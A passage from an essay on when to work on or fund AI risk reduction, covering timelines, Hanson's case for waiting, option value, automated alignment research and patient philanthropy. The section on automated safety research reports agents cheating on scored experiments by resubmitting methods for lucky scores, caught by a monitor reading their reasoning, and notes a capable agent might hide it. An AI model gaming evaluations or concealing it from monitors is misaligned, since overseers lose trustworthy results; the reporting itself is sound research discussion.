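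With the lowest estimate of every ratio, the first model gives about 0.12, which makes work on the late problem about eight times as valuable as work on the early one. With the highest estimates, work on the early problem is about 150 times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt warned that switching from one person's estimates to another's might reverse the conclusion. All the estimates also came from one institute, whose members had probably heard many of the same arguments.

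The extremes overstate the disagreement, since perhaps nobody gave all the lowest or all the highest estimates. If the first ratio stays at its median of 0.22, the early problem ranks higher in 19 of the 25 possible pairings of an estimate of *n*(*S*)/*n*(*L*) with one of *r*(*L*)/*r*(*S*). Five of the six exceptions involve the estimate of 1.4 for total work. The first model's result therefore depends mostly on whether a late danger would receive several times as much work as an early one, which seems likely for a field that is still growing.

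This result also depends on the logarithmic rule, as Cotton-Barratt pointed out. In a young field, the chance of success might rise with the square root of effort instead. The 10 in the calculation would then become about 3.2, and the answer would fall from 3.3 to 1.04, making the two problems almost equally valuable to work on. The second model would favour the late problem more strongly than before, because a 1% increase would add more to a large total than to a small one. The case for early direct work is therefore weakest in fields where returns diminish slowly.

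### Ord's broad timelines

The probabilities have changed since 2015. In *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), Ord gives 2038 as his median date for transformative AI. He means, roughly, AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals, and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His 80% interval runs from three to 100 years away. Even Daniel Kokotajlo, who is known for expecting powerful AI soon, has an 80% interval of 2027 to after 2050 for AI that matches top human experts at almost all mental tasks.

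Cotton-Barratt's early period ends in 2035. Ord puts the chance of transformative AI at about one in five within five years and one in two within twelve. Roughly, then, he thinks it is about as likely to arrive by 2035 as in the following fifty years. That would make the first ratio close to 1 instead of 0.22. If the other medians were unchanged, the first model would favour early work by a factor of about 15. But they may well have changed too, since far more people work on AI safety now than in 2015.

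Ord agrees that people should plan for an early date somewhat more than its probability alone would justify. He thinks governments, universities and civil society do too little of this. But he worries that people who already specialise in making AI go well may have gone beyond hedging and begun to bet on an early date, though he admits it is hard to know everything they are working on. Two months before the essay, in the EA Forum thread *Propose a debate topic*, he suggested a debate on whether effective altruists give too little weight to longer timelines.

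His own example is writing a book. He estimates that a book needs about five years to have a real effect, including the time to plan, write and publish it and for people to read it. Since he sees a one-in-five chance that transformative AI arrives first, the project keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. He had once thought there wasn't time for another book, and now thinks he gave that argument too much weight.

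The 80% figure accounts only for the chance that the book comes out too late, not for the extra value of quick work if AI comes early. Suppose an alternative project has its effect immediately and does three times as much good if AI arrives within five years as it does otherwise. Its expected value is 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4, where 1 is the good it does if AI comes later. To match that, the book must do 1.75 times as much good as the alternative if AI comes later (1.4 divided by 0.8). Without the extra leverage, it would need to do only 1.25 times as much.

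A good long project can clear that higher bar. Wiblin (2026), in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, summarises Ord's view that a five-year project might lose 20% or even 50% of its expected value this way, but that this would matter little if the project had ten or a hundred times the impact of the alternatives. Even with a 50% chance of early arrival and threefold leverage, a project would break even if it did four times as much good. Ord says the leverage of early work is sometimes a bigger consideration than the chance of finishing too late. He guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years would, after considering AI timelines, still find it the best about half the time.

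He also distinguishes between what one person should do and what everyone should do together. Somebody should prepare for each plausible date for AI's arrival, but individuals can specialise. A researcher who can help now should carry on, while someone with a rare chance to rise to a senior government post over ten years shouldn't give it up because AI might arrive first.

### The degree reconsidered

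Early leverage can reverse a close decision. *Timelines to what?*, a post on Coefficient Giving's Substack, considers someone who could start a policy job in January 2027 or first spend two years on a master's degree. The degree would make her 40% more effective until 2036 and make no difference after that.

The post uses AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's estimates of when people will make the decisions that matter most for how AI turns out. Weighted by importance, 15% of those decisions come before 2029, 25% from 2029 to 2032, 20% from 2033 to 2036 and 40% later. Without the degree, her score up to 2036 is 15 + 25 + 20 = 60. With it, she contributes nothing before 2029 but does 1.4 times as much from 2029 to 2036, for a slightly higher score of 1.4 × (25 + 20) = 63.

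The post then gives work before 2029 three times the leverage of work from 2029 to 2036. One reason is that the problem is more neglected now. If AI takes longer, more people, including world leaders, will probably pay attention to it. Another is that people can target their work better now, because they know which companies, countries and techniques are likely to matter. Her score without the degree rises to 90 and her score with it stays at 63, so she should take the job.

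The author says the multipliers are quite possibly "totally wrong". They come from a 2024 survey of Coefficient Giving staff that asked a slightly different question. But the multiplier doesn't have to be as high as three. Anything above 1.2 would favour the job, because the two options were so close to begin with. If the degree doubled her effectiveness, her score with it would be 90, and a multiplier of three would only raise the job's score to the same level. The argument is strong against training with a modest benefit, but much weaker against training that greatly increases someone's effectiveness.

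### Three dates and two sets of guesses

All of this assumes that people have more leverage if AI comes early. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note that the philosopher William MacAskill and Mia Taylor published on 22 January, questions that assumption. It compares three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research and development:

- **The end of 2027.** One of today's leading American companies very probably builds transformative AI, in a world much like the present one. People who want to make AI safer have plenty of money but not enough time to spend most of it well.
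- **The end of 2035.** An American company or government project is still the likeliest developer, but China could be ahead, and other firms may have overtaken today's leaders. Governments have had years to get used to AI.
- **The end of 2045.** China and the United States are about equally likely to lead. The AI safety field has had nearly twenty more years to learn and grow, but may have few good ways left to spend its money.

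The note considers how much good people could do in the case of each date, leaving aside how likely each date is. Its main argument concerns AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from humans. Preventing a takeover is worth more if the future that follows is likely to be good. MacAskill and Taylor each estimated four probabilities for each date, all assuming no takeover, and multiplied the four together.

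| | Taylor: 2027 | Taylor: 2035 | Taylor: 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 | MacAskill: 2035 | MacAskill: 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tiny group takes nearly all power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| No other global catastrophe | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Enough people with good values have power | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| They reflect and cooperate well | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
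| Value of the future, as the note gives it | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

On Taylor's figures, the future is worth 1.29 times as much if AI arrives in 2035 as it is if AI arrives in 2027; on MacAskill's, 1.54 times as much. If someone could cut the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case, she would have to cut it by more than 1.29 points in the 2027 case to have more leverage there, or by more than 1.54 points on MacAskill's figures. She would also have to allow for how likely each date is.

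Both authors thought 2035 better than 2027 mainly because a sudden arrival makes it easier for a few people to seize power. They thought 2035 better than 2045 mainly because authoritarian governments, especially China's, might control more of the future by then. A reader who doubts either judgement has little reason to accept the multipliers.

MacAskill and Taylor say their inputs are personal judgements, and Taylor calls several of hers "illegible guesses". Their estimates of whether people with good enough values would have power differ by a factor of more than three, so their estimates of how good the future would be differ by a factor of nearly five. Their multipliers are closer only because each author's optimism or pessimism applies to every date and mostly cancels out when dates are compared. Taylor's four figures for 2045 multiply to 0.157, not 0.14, which lowers her estimate of 2035's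 advantage over 2045 from 1.93 to about 1.75. MacAskill and Taylor also warn that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on a different day, could make 2027 the best case.

Cotton-Barratt's models omit this consideration because they assign the same value to preventing a catastrophe whenever it happens. His dates don't match Forethought's, but as a rough check, dividing 3.3 by 1.29 or 1.54 gives 2.6 or 2.1. That reduces the advantage of early work without removing it, and the change is small compared with a range from 0.12 to 150.

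The note's advice depends on whether a person can contribute skills or money. Specialists who know the field and can start immediately should probably plan for advanced AI arriving early, because skilled people would then be scarcer than money. For funders, the note favours planning for dates closer to 2035, which leave time to build organisations and train staff. AI might also improve more gradually if it arrives later, which could give funders longer to pay for large amounts of safety work by human-level AI systems that people still control.

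They give different advice to people who want to improve the long-run future in other ways, such as by preventing coups carried out with AI. This work matters only if humanity avoids an AI takeover, which they think is more likely if AI comes later. They tentatively suggest planning for AI to arrive at dates such as 2045, although they aren't sure whether such work would achieve more then.

A funder who accepts this advice has a reason to pay any capable specialist who is ready to start now, but she may run out of specialists before she runs out of money. The number of people trained years ago then limits how much she can hedge against an early catastrophe.

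### If the date passes

On Ord's figures, there is a four-in-five chance that transformative AI will not arrive within five years. People may avoid preparing for such an early date because they fear looking foolish if it passes without transformative AI. Cotton-Barratt also thought that people's liking for close, concrete problems might lead them to do too much work for an early date. He thought the fear was probably stronger, and took this as another reason to encourage early work. He was guessing about motives in 2015, and his guess may no longer hold for today's specialists if Ord is right about them.

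The more serious risk is that the public may ignore later warnings if a whole field has sounded certain of an early date. Cotton-Barratt raised this danger but didn't explain how to guard against it. As one precaution, Ord suggests giving a range of dates instead of a single year. He says most people treat a named year as the point when they can start complaining that the event hasn't happened. He expects such complaints in 2027 about *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and others. They meant it as an illustration, but many news outlets reported it as a firm prediction. A range would have been more accurate, but fewer people would probably have heard about the scenario.

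Fear of regret can also put people off long projects. Wiblin reports Ord as saying that people dread spending years on something that AI suddenly makes obsolete, but that feeling like a "chump" doesn't mean they chose badly. Likewise, a researcher who prepared for an early date that passed didn't necessarily choose badly. She is better off in one respect, because she still has her skills and colleagues and can turn to the next problem. Someone whose ten-year plan is overtaken by AI in year five may have no time left to use what she built.

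## The case for waiting until the danger is visible

Ord wants people to build capacity early, and Cotton-Barratt wants some of them to start direct work early as well. The economist Robin Hanson has argued that most of this effort on AI comes too soon. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a September 2019 interview, he agreed that AI would one day be a large part of the world and would then deserve a lot of effort, but he objected to making that effort before anyone knew what the systems would look like or how firms would buy and use them.

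### Hanson's argument

Hanson gave two reasons to wait. People will know more later, which is Ord's point about nearsightedness, and money saved now will pay for more work later. Anyone who wants to spend now therefore has to show that early work has special leverage. He accepted that it sometimes does, but thought people should usually wait until a problem has appeared in a substantial form.

*Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (Hanson, 2022) gives the example of a taxi firm that hires an AI to schedule its cars. If the cars stopped arriving, the firm would soon notice and replace the AI. An AI that ran a whole company or army could do more damage before its owners cut off its supplies. But human managers and generals sometimes disobey their owners and governments too. Competitors limit what any one firm or army can do, and liability insurance can compensate bystanders. Hanson sees no reason why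 competition and insurance should fail against an AI. He adds that people have usually controlled systems by knowing in detail how they worked, which nobody can know about a system that doesn't exist yet.

He was equally doubtful about training people far in advance. In the interview, he imagined asking people in the year 1000 to found a field for the study of nuclear war or social media addiction. He said it makes sense to build a field only when building it would take roughly as long as the time left before people need it. The year 1000 is an extreme example. The physicist Leo Szilárd foresaw a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, twelve years before the first atomic bomb.

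Hanson's test doesn't always support waiting. In 2019 he thought human-level AI was probably at least a century away, which leaves plenty of time if it takes fifteen years to train people and give them experience. But Ord's median date for transformative AI, 2038, is only twelve years away, so by Hanson's test a funder who accepts that date should already be building the field.

Hanson also worried, as Cotton-Barratt did, that years of early warnings would lead the public to dismiss the subject. In 2022 he said he had no objection to small groups studying unlikely scenarios, as long as their budgets were in proportion to the odds. But he complained that so many of the people who think seriously about the long-term future had made one unlikely scenario their default.

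### Sudden jumps and steady progress

In that scenario, often called "foom", a single AI improves so quickly that it overpowers the rest of the world before anyone can respond. Hanson had debated it for years with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk. Hanson thought foom was unlikely, but he agreed that it would justify early work, because if a danger appears suddenly, at a time nobody can predict, people can use only what they have already finished.

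Suppose human-level AI is 200 years away on average. If it depends on one breakthrough, with the same chance of happening in any year, there is a 0.5% chance that it arrives next year and about a 9.5% chance that it arrives within twenty years. If it instead depends on 100 small advances, one after another, which each take two years on average and vary in the same way, the average is still 200 years. But the delays mostly even out, so the total will usually be within about 20 years of that, and there is practically no chance that human-level AI arrives within twenty years.

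Hanson thought innovation was usually closer to the second case. In every academic field a few papers collect many citations, but they account for a fairly small share of all citations. The best locomotives also improved fairly smoothly from about 1800 on. He conceded that AlphaGo, a program that beat a champion at the board game Go, looked like a jump, but thought computing had seen similar ones over the previous seventy years. In 2022 he added that jumps in narrow technologies tend to average out across a field as broad as AI.

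However, steady progress gives useful warning only to people who know how far there is to go. If someone can't tell whether 5 advances remain or 100, there is a real chance that AI will arrive early, even if every advance is small. In 2019 Hanson trusted experienced researchers' judgment that AI was not close. Ord gives a very wide range of dates and doesn't claim to know how far away it is.

Steady progress can also be fast. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, estimate that the amount of research AI systems could do is growing about 25-fold a year, while human research grows by about 4%. If those rates continued, AI would go from doing 1% as much research as people to matching them in about seventeen months, without a sudden jump.

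### Irreversible choices

Economists have a precise account of when waiting is worthwhile. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*, studied irreversible decisions, such as developing a stretch of wilderness. Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. The OECD calls this version of the idea "quasi-option value", meaning the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

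Suppose a valley would be worth $100 million if developed. If left wild, it would be worth either $40 million or $140 million, with equal odds, and people will learn which next year. The wild valley is worth $90 million on average, so anyone who had to decide today would develop it. Someone who waits can develop it if its wild value turns out to be $40 million and preserve it if that value is $140 million, for an average of (100 + 140)/2 = $120 million. Waiting is therefore worth $20 million more than developing today, minus the cost of the year's delay.

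Irreversibility can favour delay or early action, depending on whether it is the spending or the harm that can't be undone. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, points out that firms usually can't recover what they spend on an investment but can often postpone it, which gives them a reason to wait for better information. A funder who pays for a ten-year research programme is in a similar position. But if a catastrophe kills everyone, nobody is left to use the money saved or the information gained by waiting. Climate economists face the same conflict, because power stations are costly to replace and some damage to the climate is permanent.

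This reasoning is also less certain when people can choose how much to invest, not just whether to invest. Funders often have this choice, since they can pay for a small study before committing to a large programme. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the reasoning holds more widely than economists had recognised, but can fail if people are very unwilling to trade benefits in one period for benefits in another.

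### When a defence comes too late

Suppose the funder can build a specific defence now, which has a probability *q* of fitting the danger when it comes. If she waits, she can build one that certainly fits, but it has a probability *h* of being too late. The two defences cost the same, and each prevents all the harm if it fits and is ready in time. Acting now succeeds with probability *q* and waiting with probability 1 − *h*, so acting now is better when *q* > 1 − *h*.

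If *q* is 0.3, acting now succeeds 30% of the time. Waiting succeeds 80% of the time if *h* is 0.2, but only 20% of the time if *h* is 0.8. In the second case, the early defence is better than waiting, even though it will probably be the wrong defence.

She may also have a third choice, a general defence that always works but prevents only 60% of the harm. One example might be a stock of protective equipment that helps against many diseases. The table shows the average share of the harm that each plan prevents. The last two rows apply if she can afford a second defence, and if that defence is equally likely to come too late whether or not the first one fits.

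| Plan | *h* = 0.2 | *h* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Specific defence now | 30% | 30% |
| Specific defence later | 80% | 20% |
| General defence now | 60% | 60% |
| Specific defence now, and another later if needed | 86% | 44% |
| General defence now, and a specific one later | 92% | 68% |

If she can put only one defence in place and thinks the two values of *h* are equally likely, waiting prevents 50% of the harm on average. The general defence prevents 60%, so it is the best choice, although it would be second best if she knew *h* was 0.2. If she can put two in place, starting with the general defence is better for both values of *h*.

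Hanson would add that her savings grow while she waits, so she could buy a bigger or better defence later. That helps only if the defence arrives in time, so his argument depends on *h* being low. Much of the disagreement with him is about whether *h* is low.

### Urgency without a jump

Wei Dai, a cryptographer who also writes about AI, replied to an earlier essay by Hanson with four reasons for urgency that don't depend on one AI suddenly taking over. The reasons concern alignment, or giving AI systems goals that match what people want.

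His first reason was that property rights may not protect people from AIs far more capable than they are, even if many AIs share power. Another was that alignment is an extra requirement, which could make a system more expensive to design and run. If the first human-level AIs lack it, aligned ones may never catch up with them in the market. AIs could also gain control of the economy over a period that seems long to them but short to people. Finally, by the time everyone can see that alignment is hard, much more capable AIs may be close, and they might be able to change what people believe and value. People would then need an equally capable aligned AI to protect them.

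Hanson answered that solving a problem mostly takes resources, not time, and that people could spend heavily once they saw signs of trouble. Dai thought that safe alignment might depend on hard philosophical questions that could take a century to answer even if people started at once, an extreme case of serial depth. Hanson doubted that answering such questions would help much. Dai also pointed out that researchers can't save this year's time for later, as funders can save money.

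Hanson's 2022 essay partly answers the first and third of Dai's reasons. He argued that firms and governments are already much more intelligent than any one person, and that people don't seem much worse off for it. But firms and governments need people as workers, customers and soldiers, which gives people some power over them. If AIs could fill all those roles, people would lose that power, even if the change were gradual. Dai's reasons show how a danger that everyone can see might still be too advanced to stop, though they don't give a value for *h*.

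### What can wait for better AI

Waiting may also make sense if AI will soon be able to do the work. MacAskill and Moorhouse partly agree with the view that people should concentrate on aligning superintelligent AI and leave everything else for it to solve. For example, someone who searches for new drugs by hand today helps only until AI can search much faster. They also see little value in most early work on nanotechnology, which they expect to come late, though they want a few people to develop expertise in it.

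Some who argue for waiting would still start early if a danger will arrive before AI can help with it, if the opportunity to act will close before then, or if early work would make AI help available sooner.

| Should people wait? | Reason | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Usually | AI will soon do the same work much faster | Searching for drugs by hand |
| Usually | The danger will come after AI can help | Nanotechnology |
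| No | The danger will come before AI can help | People using AI to seize power |
| No | Early decisions set precedents | Rules for autonomous weapons |
| No | The work takes years, even with good advice | Negotiating a treaty |
| No | Agreement depends on not knowing who will win | A deal between the United States and China to share the benefits of AI |
| No | The work brings AI help forward | Changing rules that stop officials from using advanced AI |

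Precedent also matters in space law. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected governments to make major new agreements on outer space by around 2027, and the last important one had lasted nearly sixty years. If a new agreement lasts as long, it could govern who may claim resources beyond Earth long after AI has made those resources easier to reach.

The deal between the United States and China has the tightest deadline. Suppose each has an even chance of winning the race to superintelligent AI, and each values its share of the world's resources by the square root of that share, so each additional gain matters less. Without a deal, the expected value to each is 0.5. If they agree that the winner will give the loser 20%, it rises to about 0.67. Both therefore gain by signing while they don't know who will win. Afterwards, a deal would reduce the value of the winner's share from 1 to 0.89, so the winner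 would have no selfish reason to agree. The deal would also need some means of enforcement.

Leaving problems for future AI to solve depends on predicting what AI will be able to do, and when, and on being able to trust it. If people leave ten problems to a future system and that system is misaligned, all ten plans fail. Alignment is therefore the riskiest task to leave for later, unless AI systems that people already understand and control can do some of the research.

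### Tests of automated safety research

*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) described an agent, a program that carries out long tasks with little supervision, which reduced several kinds of bad behaviour in AI models. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) was a much larger study. It covered ten kinds of failure, including deception, agreeing with a user's false beliefs and helping with harmful requests, all chosen because public tests for them already existed.

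For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They ran on Claude Opus 4.8, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, where some of the researchers worked. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method, used it to train a small AI model for about 30 minutes and received a score. It could then see what the other agents had found and try again. The researchers banned methods that copied a stronger model's answers or used the test questions, and rejected any that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, college-level knowledge or following instructions.

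The agents found methods that reduced all ten failures. Their top-scoring methods also improved results on tests the agents had never seen, and the methods the researchers chose for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the failure.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 safety researchers for ideas, giving each up to eight hours. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven failures for which people submitted one, after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers never saw how their ideas scored, so they couldn't improve them. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. Chen and colleagues accept that the comparison is not direct.

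A smaller experiment is closer to what a company might do in practice. Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8, which had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8 after full training. But Sonnet 5 was working directly towards the score that the researchers reported, and the test covered only ten failures, so good results don't establish that the model was almost as safe in other respects.

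An earlier experiment, which Anthropic announced in April in *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), had a more striking result but also a clearer failure. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked nine agents to train a strong AI model using only a weaker model's judgements. This is a small version of the problem people will face if they have to supervise AI smarter than they are. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than the weaker one, and 1 meant it did as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two of the researchers reached 0.23 after spending seven days adjusting existing methods, while the agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

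The researchers then tried one of the agents' better methods, though not the best, on a full-sized Anthropic model. It improved the result by half a point, too little to distinguish from chance. Wen and colleagues suspect they applied it badly, but they also say the agents tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they started with.

Agents also cheated in both experiments. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, usually when an agent resubmitted the same method to try for a luckier score. None of these attempts produced a method they reported. Their monitor could read the agents' reasoning, and the agents were not trying hard to hide the cheating, though a more capable agent might.

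### Errors that nobody notices

A computer could score these experiments, but much safety research can't be scored that way. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that automated research could convince people that a dangerous AI is safe, even if the AI agents doing the research aren't trying to deceive anyone. People have to judge what a test result implies about a more powerful AI in situations too dangerous to test, and their judgement may be systematically wrong. Training agents to satisfy human reviewers would then leave mainly the errors that reviewers don't notice.

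People can also easily overestimate how much a group of studies proves. Suppose each of three studies has a 10% chance of wrongly finding an AI safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is one in 1,000. But if half of each study's risk comes from a flaw they share, the chance is at least one in 20. Agents that run on the same model may well share flaws, and they can produce far more studies than people can check.

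Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, accept that human research has many of the same problems. In most sciences, later experiments eventually expose the mistakes, but that may be too late if the mistake was to release a dangerous AI. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not extend to research this hard to check. They also expect some serious failures to appear only after an AI has worked for days. Each experiment would take much longer than 30 minutes, and safety might improve more slowly than the AI's other abilities.

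### What human research is still worth

For problems with good tests, the case for waiting has become much stronger. Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150 an hour, while Wen and colleagues' agents cost about $22 an hour, including computing, so the same money buys nearly seven times as many hours of agent work. A person who spends next year looking for better ways to stop a small model from flattering its users may be like the chemist searching for drugs by hand. In Cotton-Barratt's model, this lowers *n*, the usefulness of present work.

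Past human research has still been useful because the agents learned from it, and they would have had less of it to learn from if everyone had followed Hanson's advice in 2019. One technique that people had already published was the basis for 98% of the agents' methods for stopping models from agreeing with false beliefs. When Chen and colleagues removed the agents' initial review of earlier research, the agents closed 21% of the gap on that failure, down from 29%, although this was a single run.

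It is less clear whether agents still need people to guide them. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, agents did much better when each started with a different research direction. Chen and colleagues gave agents ideas from human researchers and found no improvement, even when each of the five agents had a different idea. Chen and colleagues used a newer model and included the literature review, and either might explain the different result.

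Both groups leave it to people to decide what to measure. Wen and colleagues expect that the main obstacle in alignment research will become designing tests that agents can't pass by finding a shortcut. People can start designing these tests now, and a good test becomes more valuable as the agents that use it become cheaper. It also makes little sense to delay research on how to check work that has no clear score, because people need the answer before they can rely on agents to do that work.

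Present-day AI also meets some of Hanson's conditions for starting. Researchers can now study working systems in detail, and they can see and measure the failures in these experiments. His argument for waiting still applies to dangers that depend on designs nobody has built. For those, a funder might wait and then pay for a lot of automated research in a short time. She would need to have the money ready, because a thousand agents running day and night at $22 an hour each would cost about $530,000 a day.

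## The case for saving money for later

Patient philanthropy means investing a charitable fund for decades, sometimes for more than a century, before giving it away. If $1,000 earns 5% a year after inflation, it grows to about $131,500 in 100 years. Hanson mentioned this growth as one reason to wait, but patient philanthropists treat it as the main reason. This reason would apply even if nobody learned anything new in the meantime.

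Suppose the funder who faces a danger in either year 5 or year 40 can afford one extra researcher-year now. In the earlier example with ten researchers, that researcher-year was worth eight times as much if the danger arrived in year 5 as in year 40. If she invests the money at 5% instead, it will pay for about seven researcher-years just before year 40, but for none if the danger arrives in year 5 without warning. Saving is better unless she puts the chance of the early date above 43%. If the field grows by 10% a year, the extra researcher-year is worth 72 times as much in the early case, and the threshold falls to about 8%.

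### Returns and rising costs

Saving money for later does more good only if the money grows faster than the cost of doing good. *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy*, a forum post using 2025 data, makes this comparison for gifts to people in poverty. It assumes that a dollar is worth half as much to someone whose income has doubled. Shares have returned about 5.2% a year after inflation over 125 years, while the income threshold for the poorest tenth of the world has grown by 2.62% a year over the last 35. At those rates, a small gift would do about 3.5 times as much good if it were invested for 50 years before being given, and 12 times as much if invested for 100.

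That advantage depends heavily on the assumptions behind it. In the comments, the post's author noted that GiveWell, which evaluates charities, sometimes assumes that doubling a person's income cuts the value of a dollar to them by about two-thirds. Under that assumption, the gain over 100 years falls from 12-fold to 2.6-fold, and a 1% yearly chance of losing the fund cancels it. The author had no simple model or evidence of how the cost of reducing existential risk changes over time.

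### When funders discount the future differently

In *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (2024), the economist Philip Trammell finds a less obvious reason to save. He models two funders who care about the same public good, so each benefits from whatever the other spends on it. They differ only in their discount rates, which measure how much less they value a benefit for each year it is delayed. Such differences are common. In a survey of effective altruists that Trammell cites, 44% of the 377 people who answered the question didn't discount benefits merely for coming later, while 10% discounted them by 5% a year or more.

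Each funder starts with a fixed sum, earns interest at the same rate and chooses how much to spend at every moment. Each can see what the other has spent and respond. The benefit at any moment depends on their combined spending, with diminishing returns.

In the simplest equilibrium (a pair of plans that neither funder would want to change alone), the impatient funder pays for everything until her money runs out, and the patient funder spends nothing until then. The patient funder waits because, by his standards, the impatient one is already spending too much on the present, so anything he added now would go where money is least scarce. Even a slight difference in discount rates produces this split.

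The formula for the date of the switch is simplest if every doubling of spending adds the same benefit. Let *A* be the impatient funder's starting sum and *D* her discount rate, and let *B* and *d* be the patient funder's. Then

date of switch = ln(1 + *k* × *AD*/(*Bd*)) / *D*.

If both funders commit to their plans at the start, *k* is 1. If they can respond to each other, *k* is e^(*d*/*D* − 1), which is less than 1, so the switch comes sooner. The table gives the dates for discount rates of 4% and 1%.

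| Patient funder's share of the money | Switch if both commit at the start | Switch if they can respond |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Year 90 | Year 72 |
| 50% | Year 40 | Year 27 |
| 90% | Year 9 | Year 5 |

The difference between the two columns is the impatient funder's first-mover advantage. She knows that the patient funder will take over when her money is gone, so she can spend it faster. Suppose each has $50 million and earns 5%. Alone, she would spend $2 million in the first year, but with a patient partner she spends about $3.1 million. When she runs out, combined spending drops from about $4 million a year to $1.9 million. The patient funder would have preferred her to spread her money over more years, but he can do nothing once she has spent it.

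A patient funder does much better by waiting than by spending at an impatient funder's pace. American law requires charitable foundations to pay out at least 5% of their assets each year. In Trammell's model, a patient funder with a very small share of the total funding would give up nearly all of his money to escape a rule like that. His money achieves little while the impatient funder is spending millions, but it could achieve a great deal once those millions are gone.

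### Where Trammell's result fails

If both funders have the same discount rate, neither has a special reason to wait. Any split of the spending between them is an equilibrium as long as the total follows the path they both want.

Funders with different rates can also do better than the split by cooperating. Trammell shows that they can sustain any affordable plan they both prefer to the split, provided each threatens to return to it if the other cheats. He singles out the split because it is the only outcome that also follows from games with an end date, as that date moves further into the future. Two foundations that talk to each other might well agree on a better plan.

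Some donors care only about their own giving. If the impatient funder is one of them, another funder's saving won't make her spend faster, and she loses her first-mover advantage. In that case, if her discount rate is 4% and the patient funder's is 1%, a patient funder who holds more than three-quarters of the money should start spending immediately, while one who holds less should still wait.

For catastrophic risks, the case for saving depends most on how fast the opportunities disappear. At 5% interest, money doubles in about 14 years. If a dollar spent in year 14 would reduce the chance of extinction by less than half as much as a dollar spent today, both funders should prefer to spend today, however patient they are. Trammell's result about waiting applies to extinction only if opportunities lose value more slowly than savings grow. He also proves it only for funders who commit to their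 plans at the start.

His main model also leaves out much of what worries real savers. In the model, investments carry no risk, the sums don't grow through new donations, and funders know each other's preferences. A funder who expects transformative AI in twelve years would need a separate reason to believe that her opportunities will last until she has spent her savings.

### The hinge of history

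People who think the present is unusually important have a reason to spend now. The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote that we live "during the hinge of history", because new technology could destroy humanity or secure its future within a few centuries. *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (MacAskill, 2020) measures how influential a time is by how much good a person can expect to do by spending a given amount of resources directly at that time instead of investing it. Investing here includes persuading other people to become altruists, as well as buying shares.

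MacAskill argued that people today are very unlikely to be among the most influential ever. If humanity survives, an enormous number of people may live in the future. Someone who knew nothing about her place in history should therefore think it very unlikely that she was among the most influential few, and should need very strong evidence to change her mind. He also argued that people's knowledge and ability to shape the future have grown over time, so later people will probably have more influence than we do.

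One reply is that this period is unusual because economic growth can't continue at its present pace for many thousands of years. According to *Some initial thoughts on "Are We Living At The Hinge Of History"?*, a reader's notes on the paper, MacAskill answered that this would only mean that the most important time falls somewhere in the next few thousand years. Rapid change might even reduce people's influence, because it makes planning harder.

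Mogensen (2023), in *The Hinge of History Hypothesis*, criticised both of MacAskill's arguments and found his definition of influence ambiguous. The starting probability that this century is the most influential also depends on how one handles uncertainty about the length of history. Suppose humanity is equally likely to last 3,000 or 10 million centuries in total, where the shorter history would mean that it ends soon. The average length is about 5 million centuries, which suggests a starting probability of one in 5 million. But a century picked at random has a one-in-3,000 chance of being the most influential in the short history and a one-in-10-million chance in the long one. These chances average about one in 6,000, which is over 800 times higher.

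Another objection is that if the risk of extinction this century is 20% and humanity would otherwise have a vast future, the people who can reduce that risk are bound to be among the most influential ever. Anyone who starts out thinking such influence almost impossible must also be almost certain that the risk is tiny or that the future will be short. That is a strong assumption to make before looking at any evidence about nuclear weapons, pathogens or AI.

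The funder can decide without settling this debate, because she doesn't need to compare the present with all of history. At a 5% annual return, her money grows 4.3-fold in 30 years. She should spend now if a dollar does more than 4.3 times as much good today as it would then, even if some distant future century will matter more. MacAskill has since argued, with Moorhouse, that some decisions about AI can't wait, which is compatible with thinking that later centuries will be more influential.

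### How much one century's safety is worth

The value of spending now also depends on what happens to risk after this century. *High risk, low reward* (Thorstad 2023) starts with a model in which every century has the same value *v* and the same extinction risk *r*. The expected value of the future is then *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. If the risk is 20% per century, the future is worth only four centuries like this one.

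Suppose someone removes a fraction *f* of this century's risk and leaves later risks unchanged. The chance of surviving the century rises by *fr*. Survival is worth *v*/*r*, which covers this century and the expected centuries after it. The gain is therefore

*fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*.

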